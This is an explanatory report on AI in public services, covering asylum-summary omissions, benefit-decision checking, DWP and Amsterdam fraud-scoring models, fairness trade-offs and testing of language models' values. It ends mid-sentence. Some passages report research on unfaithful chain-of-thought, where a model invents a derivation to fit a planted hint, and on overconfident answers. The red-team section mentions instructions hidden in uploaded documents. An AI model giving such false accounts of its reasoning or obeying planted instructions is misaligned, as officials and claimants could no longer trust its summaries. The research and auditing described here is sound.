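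Training can make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer a changed question. This improved the detection of influential hints by 35 points, but improved predictions about more general changes by only 2 points. It did not help with hints that argued against an answer. The training also does not remove the hints' influence, so a model may still defer to a colleague's opinion as often as before and only disclose it more often.

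### What research on model internals can tell a caseworker

Some researchers study the numbers inside a model instead of the text it produces. In a method called activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy some of its internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, those values carried information that affected the answer.

Examining a model's internal values can show that its written reasoning is a false account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal values showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues,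 2026) presents a method that translates the activity in a model's successive layers into words and trains a classifier to detect where the written reasoning departs from that activity.

None of these methods yet lets a caseworker find out why a model produced a particular summary. Detailed methods are slow and scale poorly to the largest models, while those that need less computation mostly reveal correlations. Most methods analyse single tokens, although expressing a reason usually takes a whole sentence. Models also have backup mechanisms that can produce the same answer, so a researcher who blocks one mechanism may see no change and wrongly conclude that it did not matter. An authority that rents a model through a vendor's cloud service usually cannot inspect the model's internal computations.

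A specialist with full access might be able to show that a passage in the transcript affected a sentence in the summary. Explaining why the summary omits an arrest is much harder, because there is no output to trace back. Barez and colleagues see promise in building models with sparser connections, which are easier to follow, but such models would have to be impractically large to perform as well as today's models. For now, a caseworker who doubts a recommendation will learn more by correcting or removing the disputed fact and rerunning the tool several times.

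### Facts that a summary leaves out

An official who doubts a statement in a summary can look it up in the transcript. A missing fact leaves nothing to doubt. Suppose a claimant says the following in an asylum interview:

1. "Men from a gang came to my shop every month for money. In May I stopped paying."
2. "In June they broke my windows, and I went to the police station to report it."
3. "The officer at the desk was one of the men who collected the money. He kept my identity card and told me to go home."
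4. "In July I went to my sister in the capital. In September I left the country."

The tool produces this summary: "The claimant stopped paying a gang in May. In June, its members broke the windows of her shop, and she reported this to the police. In July she moved to her sister's home in the capital, and she left the country in September."

Every statement in the summary is true, and it seems complete. But it leaves out the third passage, which may decide the claim, because the official has to consider whether the state was willing and able to protect her. The summary is also misleading, since a report to the police suggests that she could turn to them for help. A chain of thought might not reveal this omission, because the model could write several careful paragraphs about the gang and never mention the officer.

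The best evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where language models draft notes of consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Developers often have a second language model check the notes, so Fox and colleagues tested how well this works. They built 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one error, and recorded how often the checker gave the faulty copy a lower score. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. Eight checker designs did it for 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but for only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

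Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives the checker nothing to look up. They got better results by having it first list the facts in the transcript and then search the note for each one. Their more sensitive version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the sound notes. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would miss about 63 of them and wrongly flag about 56 others. Fox works for a company, Composo, and the notes were clinical, so the rates for asylum interviews could be quite different.

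These results are about software, but Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors who reviewed notes caught omissions about as often as factual errors. People may therefore be better than automated checkers at catching omissions, provided they have the source and the time to read it.

*OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) presents software that learns from old summaries which sentences in medical records clinicians considered worth including. It then shows the reader important sentences that a generated summary does not cover. This cost at most $0.13 per summary, so checking the roughly 55,000 asylum summaries of the first months would cost about $7,000 if interviews were no more expensive to process than medical notes. An asylum authority would need summaries that people wrote before the summary tool was introduced, and the software would copy their habits. If officials used to leave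 out what claimants told them about corrupt police, it would treat such passages as unimportant.

### Links and extracted facts

The British asylum summaries lacked references linking each sentence to the passage it was based on. Such links would let officials open the passage with one click and check for invented or distorted facts. A link can be wrong, but if the model has to quote the supporting words exactly, ordinary software can check that they appear in the transcript.

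Citations do much less to reveal omissions. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which concerns answers about academic papers, similarly distinguishes incorrect statements, which people can catch by auditing citations, from incomplete answers, which require other methods, such as a list of required items. In the shop example, every sentence of the summary would have a correct link despite the omission.

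A developer could, however, use the links in reverse and highlight every passage of the transcript that no summary sentence refers to. The third passage would then stand out. In a 50-page interview, most of the text would probably be highlighted, so the official would still have to read a great deal, but she would at least know which passages the summary does not cover.

A stricter design limits the language model to extracting facts. The model fills in fields such as household size and monthly income, and links each to its source. An official confirms the entries, and a rules-based tool then calculates the result. Young describes a research version called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into program code and a separate program solves it. The reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful because the answer comes from running the code.

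With this design, an authority can explain the calculation exactly and needs to check only the extraction. If the form has a field for the police response, the official will also notice that the shopkeeper's entry is blank. But the form will have no fields for facts that its designers did not foresee, and some questions do not fit into fields at all. For example, the credibility of an account of persecution cannot be settled by a table in the way that a rule can compare an income with a limit.

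### Checking explanations against legal rules

Software can also check the explanation that an authority sends to a claimant. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system built to do this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The system is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines a neural network, here a language model, with formal logic.

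The language model translates the programme's regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its legal source. It also translates the explanation in the agency's notice into the same form, and other software extracts the facts of the case. A program called a solver then checks whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the decision can all be true together. If they cannot, the solver returns a small set of rules that produce the contradiction.

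In one case, a county stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. The relevant rule becomes:

gross income > limit for household size → not eligible

His wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefit of $1,950.30 came to $2,678.41 a month, above the example's limit of $2,082. The solver found the notice consistent with the rule. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule as its source.

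Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases from a register of appeal decisions, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. They report that the solver was right 97.7% of the time. It was less precise about which rules were at fault. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of returned rules that are correct (precision, P) with the share of correct rules that it returns (recall, R):

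F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. The paper says that the expected rule was consistently among those returned. If that means recall was 1, a score of 0.51 implies that only about one in three rules returned in income cases was the expected one.

The test was also easy, because the researchers created every faulty case by reversing the outcome. An agency is unlikely to approve benefits on the ground that someone earns too much. It is more likely to apply the wrong limit, overlook an exception or count income it should ignore. The evaluation does not show how often the system would catch such errors.

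The income case shows how an error could go unnoticed. The hearing record contains two limits for a household of one, the standard $1,354 and a higher limit of $2,082 for a special category of household. The county's calculation used $1,354, but the worked example uses $2,082. The man's income exceeded both, so the result was the same. For someone with an income of $1,700, the result would depend on which limit the software extracted. The same language model also translates both the law and the notice, so if it mistranslates a term the same way in both, the translations will appear to agree.

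Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that formal rules cannot capture open-ended standards or discretion, and that a contradiction shows only that the explanation fails, not that the decision was wrong. Consistency does not show that the decision was right either, because the solver takes the recorded facts as given, even if they come from a summary that left out the decisive fact.

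## How a public aim becomes the target of a scoring model

A solver can check a benefit decision against a rule because the rule is written down. A scoring model ranks people by its prediction of a quantity that developers chose, even if parliament would have chosen another. Getting from the statute to a score takes six steps, and each involves a choice about whose interests count.

| Step | Value choice | Who usually makes it |
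|---|---|---|
| Public aim | Which of the statute's duties the tool should serve | Ministers and senior officials |
| Proxy | Which measurable outcome counts as success | Programme managers and analysts |
| Training records | Whose past judgements the model learns from | Analysts, limited by what earlier staff recorded |
| Features | Which facts may count against a person | Developers, with legal advice |
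| Cut-off | How many needless checks to accept for each error found | Managers, often guided by staff numbers |
| Action | What happens to people above the cut-off | Operational managers |

Arrangements vary, but parliament rarely takes part in any step after writing the statute.

### From the statute to the records

Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, shows how a public aim can narrow. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) must pay claimants on time and in full, and a payment above or below the legal amount does not conform with Parliament's intentions. Across all benefits in 2025–26, DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion through fraud and error and underpaid an estimated £1.2 billion through official error. Claimants missed out on a further £3.7 billion through their own mistakes. The auditor does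 not count that sum as irregular because claimants have no legal right to the money until they report the relevant facts.

DWP's Targeted Case Review programme re-examines existing Universal Credit claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that DWP mainly judges the programme by estimated savings, meaning past overpayments found and future ones prevented. Correcting an underpayment adds nothing to these savings, although it serves the statute just as well. DWP's *TCR Update* (2022), an early board paper, describes a plan to compare higher-risk cases with random ones "to find the most lucrative".

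The choice of proxy determines who gets a review, even when a model predicts its target with perfect accuracy. Suppose one claim has a 5% chance of containing a £6,000 overpayment, and another has a 40% chance of containing a £1,000 underpayment. A model that predicts savings ranks the first claim higher, because its expected saving is £300 and the second's is zero, while a model that predicts errors of any kind ranks the second higher.

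The best-known failure of a proxy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software that selected patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston et al., 2022) recommends examining this kind of problem when deciding whether to build a model at all.

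The training records bring in the judgements of earlier staff, because they over-represent whoever those staff used to suspect.

Developers often leave out sensitive features such as nationality, but other facts can stand in for them. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients* describes a municipality whose model did not use nationality, age or health. The municipality then examined whether related information, such as language skills, could reveal a person's origin. It could not rule this out and stopped developing an improved model.

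The last step, action, determines the consequences of a mistake. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a DWP model that identifies child maintenance payments at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. A false alarm there probably leads to an unnecessary offer of help, whereas one in a fraud model means that someone has to prove their honesty.

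### Where to put the cut-off

Let p be the probability that a claim contains an error. Let B be the benefit of finding the error, minus what the review costs, and let C be the cost of a needless review to the authority and the claimant together. A review is worth doing if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging this gives the cut-off:

p > C / (B + C)

If a needless review does a quarter as much harm as finding an error does good, the authority should review every claim with a probability of error above 20%. A cut-off of 50% implies that the harm and the good are equal. Every cut-off therefore implies a judgement about how much it matters to bother an innocent person, even if the managers who set it were only thinking about how many cases their staff could handle.

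IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab which found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) contains the same figure, based on 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025. With p = 0.21, the rule becomes:

C / B < 0.21 / 0.79 ≈ 0.27

If an average of 21% of reviews find an error, reviewing is justified only when a needless review costs less than about 27% of the value of finding an error.

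DWP spent about £358 million on reviews over those three years and says that finding errors saved £1,168 million, which leaves a financial surplus of £810 million. That is about £890 for each of the roughly 906,000 people whose claims were correct. On these figures, the programme is worthwhile if a needless review does the claimant less than about £890 of harm on average.

Claimants have two weeks to send the evidence DWP asks for, and usually have a telephone interview afterwards. DWP may suspend their payments if they miss the deadline. Many people would probably accept £890 for that much paperwork, but it might not cover the harm to someone who cannot pay the rent because the payments have stopped. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review, and concludes that the scheme raises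 significant questions about fair process. Such interviews can show how a review can harm people, but 22 are too few to establish the average harm.

The £890 figure is also only as reliable as the savings estimate, for which DWP has to assume how long each overpayment would have continued undetected. The estimate counts recovered money as a pure gain, although a claimant who repays money overpaid through an honest mistake loses what the Treasury receives.

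Some reviews can also fail the test even when the average passes. If half of the reviewed claims had a 35% chance of error and the other half had a 7% chance, the average would still be 21%. Reviewing the second half would make sense only if a needless review cost less than about 8% of the value of finding an error.

It is hard to tell from DWP's figures whether targeting helps. In 2024–25, reviews found errors in 20% of claims, while the rate in the random sample for DWP's annual statistics was 24%. DWP told the National Audit Office that the two rates are hard to compare, because the reviews look for larger errors and the sample includes any error of 10p or more. DWP's equality analysis concluded that targeting raises the rate of errors found by about 12 percentage points. Both results can be correct if the random sample contains many small errors.

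### The model on trial and its confidential criteria

None of these figures describes the model that DWP is now testing to select claims for review. In *Universal Credit*, an answer to Parliament, Western (2024) stated that DWP did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to choose these cases. At that time it selected them by simple rules or at random. The 21% figure covers reviews of claims selected in those ways, so it does not measure how well the model performs.

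According to IBTimes UK, the department's permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, said the model helps officials prioritise cases and that DWP would consider alternatives if it did not work as expected. Staff will continue to make the decisions. DWP also said some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

The case for confidentiality is fairly strong where the target is fraud, since dishonest claimants could game the criteria if they knew them. Suspected fraud accounts for most of the money DWP overpays in Universal Credit. But DWP also insists that claim reviews "are not fraud investigations", and secrecy harms people who make honest mistakes. If they knew which circumstances often lead to errors, they could correct their claims before a debt builds up.

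Confidentiality also need not cover everything about the model. A list of its features and their weights could help a fraudster, but it is much harder to see how anyone could exploit knowing that it predicts savings, or how often it finds an error in the claims it selects. That information would let outsiders judge the two most important value choices, the proxy and the cut-off.

DWP's experience with an earlier model suggests that it can publish more than it first thinks. Since 2022 it has used machine learning to flag risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. In 2024 it withheld its fairness analysis of this model, saying that publication would make the model less effective, but it published a detailed analysis the following year. Older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to be referred without good cause, and the usual payment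 delay was one day. DWP kept the model, which was about three times as good as random selection at identifying fraud risk.

That analysis covered only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few claimants had answered the optional questions about the others. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* complains that DWP also heavily redacts its equality and data protection documents. The campaign group wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. This would be a demanding standard because, as the advances model shows, an authority may find a disparity long before it can explain it.

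### Why fairness measures conflict

DWP considers its advances model fair if it selects people from each group at a rate consistent with the level of fraud in that group. Other authorities use other measures of fairness. Some of these measures are incompatible when the groups have different base rates, that is, when errors are more common in one group than in another.

In the invented example below, the model flags 60% of incorrect claims and 10% of correct ones in both groups. The last column shows group A again with a stricter cut-off.

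| | Group A | Group B | Group A, stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect claims | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Incorrect claims flagged | 60 | 180 | 36 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 | 70 | 14 |
| Share of incorrect claims flagged | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 10% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 60% | 28% | 28% |

With one cut-off for everyone, people with correct claims are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. But a flag is wrong 60% of the time in group A and 28% of the time in group B, so an investigator who treats all flags alike is too suspicious of group A. The stricter cut-off for group A makes flags equally reliable in both groups, but a person with a correct claim is then about six times as likely to face an investigation in group B as in group A.

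No better algorithm would remove the conflict, short of one that never flags a correct claim. If b is the base rate, t the share of incorrect claims flagged and f the share of correct claims flagged, then:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + tb]

A model may catch the same share of errors in two groups and wrongly flag the same share of correct cases in each. If errors are more common in one group, the share of flagged cases that really contain errors will still be higher in that group, unless the model never flags a correct case or catches no errors.

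Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* goes further, claiming that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The formula does not support this, because a model that does badly on several measures can improve on all of them for a while. The conflict becomes unavoidable only as the measures approach equality.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

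Amsterdam tried harder than most authorities to get these choices right. The city wanted a model to select welfare applications for investigation, so that it could investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to outperform its caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups, an obvious concern after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

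For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable kind of additive model, with 15 features and no direct information about gender or ethnic background. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists the model's data sources, which covered applicants' housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it needed investigation. A second officer then investigated, and an official from another department decided. When journalists asked for documents and code, the city supplied them at once.

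The city trained the model on its own past investigations and admitted that the labels in them were open to subjective interpretation. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
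| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the second measure so that wrongful investigations would burden each group equally.

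This choice was defensible, but it would not have protected honest applicants equally. The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, an honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged, and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 34% chance. Part of the difference between the 47% and 60% may come from the labels, if caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants' applications.

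To reduce the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among applicants who had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data the model learned from. Before the change, people with non-Western nationalities had been almost twice as likely as those with Western ones to be wrongly flagged, and afterwards the two groups were nearly equal. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

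In the summer of 2023, the city let the model screen all new applications for about three months. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, but the chance of one finding a problem hardly changed. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the project.

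The extra investigations have a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas the city's staff had flaged only about 7% of beneficiaries. If half of the training cases needed investigation and 7% of real ones did, the odds behind a score of 0.56 would shrink to:

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

The 56% cut-off corresponds to a probability of about 9%. Under the cut-off rule, a true probability of 56% would imply that a needless investigation is somewhat worse than a missed problem, while 9% implies that it is about a tenth as bad. The city could have raised the cut-off to correct this, although the 7% rate covers only what staff flagged and the true rate may differ.

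The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the earlier data, and three months of cases may have been too few to rule out chance. Examining the model would not have explained the reversal. Everyone involved could see how each feature affected the score, but they discovered the bias by comparing outcomes between groups. Smart Check was explainable throughout and still did not match the city's aims. Its register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations among its advantages.

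### Whether to predict at all

*Against Predictive Optimization*, by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, objects to predictive optimisation as a whole, meaning the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. It argues that such systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency used to justify them. Targets differ from what the authority cares about, training data differ from the people the model is applied to, and technical fixes do not reliably remove unequal performance. Amsterdam ran into all of these problems. The paper argues that developers should bear the burden of showing that a system does no harm.

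They also argue that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. For example, DWP found in its reviews that many errors arise because people do not regularly report changes in their circumstances, so it is introducing periodic redeclaration of claims. This does not require predicting which claimants will forget, and DWP expects it to save around £1 billion over five years.

The main defence of scoring models is that human selection has the same faults, but nobody sees them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an essay titled "Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people". The comparison with Smart Check revealed that Amsterdam's caseworkers had been wrongly investigating women more often than men. An authority can also test a model on thousands of old cases, which it cannot do with its staff.

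The defence is right about measurement, but Amsterdam's experience suggests that "easier" is optimistic. The advantage also exists only where authorities test their models. An untested model can repeat the same mistake in every case, whereas caseworkers' mistakes vary. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

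Comparing the model with caseworkers also leaves out random selection, which treats every claimant alike and produces records unaffected by earlier suspicions. Random selection finds fewer errors than a model that works, so few authorities would rely on it alone. DWP already picks some claims for review at random. If agents reviewed those claims and the model's choices without knowing which were which, DWP could measure how many extra errors the model finds and compare that number with the extra burden on each group.

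## Testing a language model's values against public aims

Managers who commission a scoring model at least choose what it predicts, but when an authority buys a language model, other people have largely set the model's priorities, often without writing them down. To find out whether those priorities match the law's aims, the authority has to know where they come from and test how the model behaves.

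### Where a language model's priorities come from

A language model's priorities come from its training data, the vendor's further training, the agency's prompt and the user. During initial training, the model learns which words tend to follow which, so common views in the text influence its output more than rare ones. The choice of data sources therefore affects the results directly, as Hickok (2026) points out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*.

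The vendor then trains the model further, in a stage called post-training. People rate the model's answers, and the vendor adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Some vendors also write principles, such as when to refuse a request, and train the model to follow them. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that language models tend to lean left politically, and that this tendency appears to emerge in post-training rather than in the initial training.

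The agency adds a prompt, often a fixed template that staff never see. The user adds the documents and perhaps an opinion. The hint experiments showed that such an opinion can sway the answer.

Different organisations usually control these layers. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a chain in which the developer controls the weights and general policies, a contractor controls the prompt templates, and the public body receives outputs without an audit trail.

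### One file, two instructions

Suppose a council is deciding whether Mr Hale, who is 78, should get paid help at home. His file records that he lives alone, fell twice last month, missed his medicine on four days, cooks his own meals and has a daughter who visits three times a week. A language model summarises the file for the official.

| Instruction in the prompt | Summary |
|---|---|
| Start with the risks to the applicant. | Mr Hale, 78, fell twice last month and missed his medicine on four days. He lives alone. He cooks his own meals, and his daughter visits three times a week. |
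| Start with the applicant's strengths and existing support. | Mr Hale, 78, cooks his own meals, and his daughter visits three times a week. He lives alone. He fell twice last month and missed his medicine on four days. |

Both summaries contain every fact and add nothing, so both would pass a check for errors or omissions. But an official will probably think of danger if the summary starts with the falls, and of a man who copes if it starts with the cooking. Over thousands of files, the order of the facts could change many borderline decisions.

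Neither instruction is obviously wrong, because a care statute may require the council both to keep people safe and to help them live independently. Whoever wrote the prompt has ranked those aims for every applicant, perhaps without noticing.

### Prompts as policy

Because a prompt can set priorities in this way, Mushkani argues that public bodies should govern prompts openly instead of treating them as private working notes. The proposed "Prompt Commons" is a shared repository that stores each prompt with its author group, the value it is meant to promote and a log of every change. An auditor could trace an output to the exact prompt version used to generate it.

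The prompt repository could run under any of three sets of rules. In an open repository, any registered contributor may propose prompts, and maintainers remove only spam and unsafe content. In a curated repository, a maintainer reviews every prompt, and each release must cover a minimum range of groups and places. Under veto rules, organisations that represent affected groups can also block a prompt until reviewers accept, change or reject it, which they must do within a fixed time.

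In a pilot in a large North American city, members of community groups and other participants wrote 443 prompts about streets and public spaces. Mushkani expanded these into a repository of 3,317 prompts, partly by paraphrasing them. A language model then judged 50 short scenarios, choosing whether to prioritize cars, prioritize walking, cycling and public transport, or compromise. It chose a compromise in 24% of scenarios with a prompt by a single author, and in 48% to 52% with prompts from the repository. Twelve raters from six groups, including seniors and disabled people, scored how acceptable the outputs were to their group on a seven-point scale. The average score was 4.35 for the single-author prompt and 5.48 under veto rules.

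The pilot shows that a different prompt can change the outputs even when the model and scenarios stay the same. The pilot is much weaker evidence that open governance produces better prompts, because it used a single prompt to represent everything that one author might write. A compromise is often sensible in a decision about a street, but may not be possible in an asylum claim. Mushkani accepts that the right share of compromises depends on the task.

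Publishing prompts could make a tool easier to manipulate, so Mushkani proposes publishing each prompt's authorship and history but, where necessary, letting only authorised reviewers read the text. The coverage rules and vetoes are meant to stop well-organised groups from taking over the repository.

A more basic objection is that a well-trained model should behave much the same whatever the local prompt, so governance should concentrate on the vendor. This can be tested by comparing outputs and harms across prompts. If they don't differ, governing the prompts adds little. Nobody outside government can run that test on the British asylum summaries, because the Home Office has refused to release the prompt.

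### Questionnaires and paired cases

The easiest test is to ask the model about its values. Researchers have given models the questionnaires that match voters with political parties, and Samson and colleagues cite a study which placed ChatGPT closest to the Dutch party GroenLinks and the German Greens. This describes how the model answers political questions, but it remains an open question whether such a model also writes differently to or about citizens.

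Paired cases, such as the loan applications described earlier that differed in one feature, are closer to real casework. A summary tool produces no approval rates, so testers have to compare what its summaries emphasise. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), which examines language models in policing, warns that summaries may emphasise different things depending on the subject's gender. An official who sees only one file is unlikely to notice, because the summary may still be accurate.

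Paired cases reveal unequal treatment only for attributes that testers think to vary. They also can't reveal a fault that affects everyone, so a tool that left accounts of ill-treatment out of every asylum summary would pass.

Leaving an attribute out of the prompt doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Britain's Department for Transport uses language models to sort responses to public consultations by theme, and gives them no demographic data. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* reports that the tool was still systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. Language models may do worse on responses in poor English or slang. Staff review the list of themes, but this may not reveal that the tool has put a response under the wrong theme.

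### Comparing a model with expert judgement

Testers can also check whether a model interprets cases as practitioners do. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, working with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was concerned it stayed involved with some families longer than necessary. Its caseworkers agree on a service plan with each family, listing activities such as learning to control anger.

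The researchers gave Llama 3.1, a small model that runs offline, a case note and an activity from the plan, and asked whether the note indicated progress on that activity. One researcher also labelled all 6,031 notes from 100 families by hand and discussed doubtful ones with two co-authors who work at the agency.

| Length of case | Agreement with human labels | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as progress |
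|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the shortest cases, the figures imply a chance agreement of about 50.5%, so κ = (0.804 − 0.505) / 0.495 ≈ 0.60. A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

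The model missed 13% to 15% of relevant notes regardless of case length. But in longer cases it much more often reported progress where the human labels showed none, so a supervisor who relied on it might think a stalled case was moving.

Some errors had technical causes. The model treated any note about safety as relevant to a "safety plan", a term with a specific meaning in social work, and it failed to connect a hospital's acronym with mental health treatment. A larger model or a better prompt might fix these errors.

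Other disagreements were about what should count as progress. Under one plan, the agency was to get the parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker ended up reluctantly mediating between them to arrange visits. The co-authors from the agency said managers might not count this, because mediation is not a caseworker's main job, but acknowledged that it could count because caseworkers build trust by helping in such ways.

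Comparing a model with experts is useful only to the extent that the experts agree with each other. The study used one set of human labels, so it doesn't show how often two caseworkers would have disagreed. If they agreed on only 80% of notes, the model would have matched the labels in the shortest cases as often as a second caseworker would.

The plan can also become outdated. In the longest cases, new problems often made the plan's activities irrelevant. For example, a parent under house arrest could no longer visit a child. A model that tracked the plan perfectly would then measure an aim that the caseworker had already had to put aside.

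### Red-team audits and monitoring

In a red-team audit, testers try to make the model fail. They might add a hostile remark to a file or hide an instruction in an uploaded document. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists but not how common it is, because the testers chose difficult cases.

Monitoring covers real files in their real proportions, so it better shows how often known faults occur, but it finds only the faults that someone looks for. Complaints from users are a poor substitute, because an official who reads one summary of Mr Hale's file never sees the summary that a different prompt would have produced.

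### Amsterdam's Grip on LLMs

Amsterdam has built a set of tests, called Grip on LLMs, around values that its own staff chose. Samson and two of his co-authors work for the city, and the team consulted nine internal experts, including policymakers, project managers, a diversity officer and a sustainability officer. In March 2025, seven of the experts rated ten values. Six gave the top score to inclusion and five to factuality. In discussion, the experts said it is acceptable for a model not to answer as long as it is open about its limits, so the team made honesty a separate value. The final six values were energy use, social bias, factuality, honesty, openness about training data, and cost.

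The team also surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot. They cared most about quality and factuality, and much less about inclusion and sustainability. Samson and colleagues suggest that these users may not yet be aware of the wider risks. That is plausible, but people who use the tool daily may also better understand the consequences of a wrong answer. Everyone the team consulted worked inside the city organisation, so the residents who receive its decisions had no say in choosing the values.

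The team tested 31 models. It tested factuality with multiple-choice questions translated from English. To test honesty, it wrote 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer, such as prompts that contain a false premise, give too little information or need specialist knowledge. Three language models judged whether each answer acknowledged the problem. The team tested bias with ambiguous questions involving age and disability, and with simulated hiring decisions that varied gender and country of origin.

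| Model | Factuality (1–5) | Honesty prompts handled properly | Gap in hiring by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 14% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 4 | 21% | 0.05 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 21% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 43% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 41% | 0.04 |

No model was best on every value. Better quality generally cost more, but a higher price did not mean less bias. GPT-4o cost about ten times as much to run as Mistral Small and had a larger gap by origin.

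GPT-5 had the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score of any model tested. Samson and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward confident answers. A model that is usually right but rarely expresses doubt gives officials little indication of which answers to check. However, the team turned the models' reasoning modes off or down as far as possible and added no prompt of its own. A city tool might do better if its prompt told the model to express uncertainty.

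Samson and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are proxies for the values. Some of these proxies are distant. Most models got the top mark for summarising, but they were tested on translated news articles, which is weak evidence of whether they would keep the decisive fact in a benefits file. The bias tests cover far fewer than the sixteen protected grounds Amsterdam recognises, which include religion, nationality and social class. The team considers whether a good bias score predicts fairer treatment in benefits or fraud work to be one of the most important open questions. It recommends using the overview to shortlist models and then testing them on the actual task.

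### Why passing does not confirm alignment

Even a test on the actual task covers a small sample. Suppose testers run n files and find no fault. The highest fault rate p that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, follows from:

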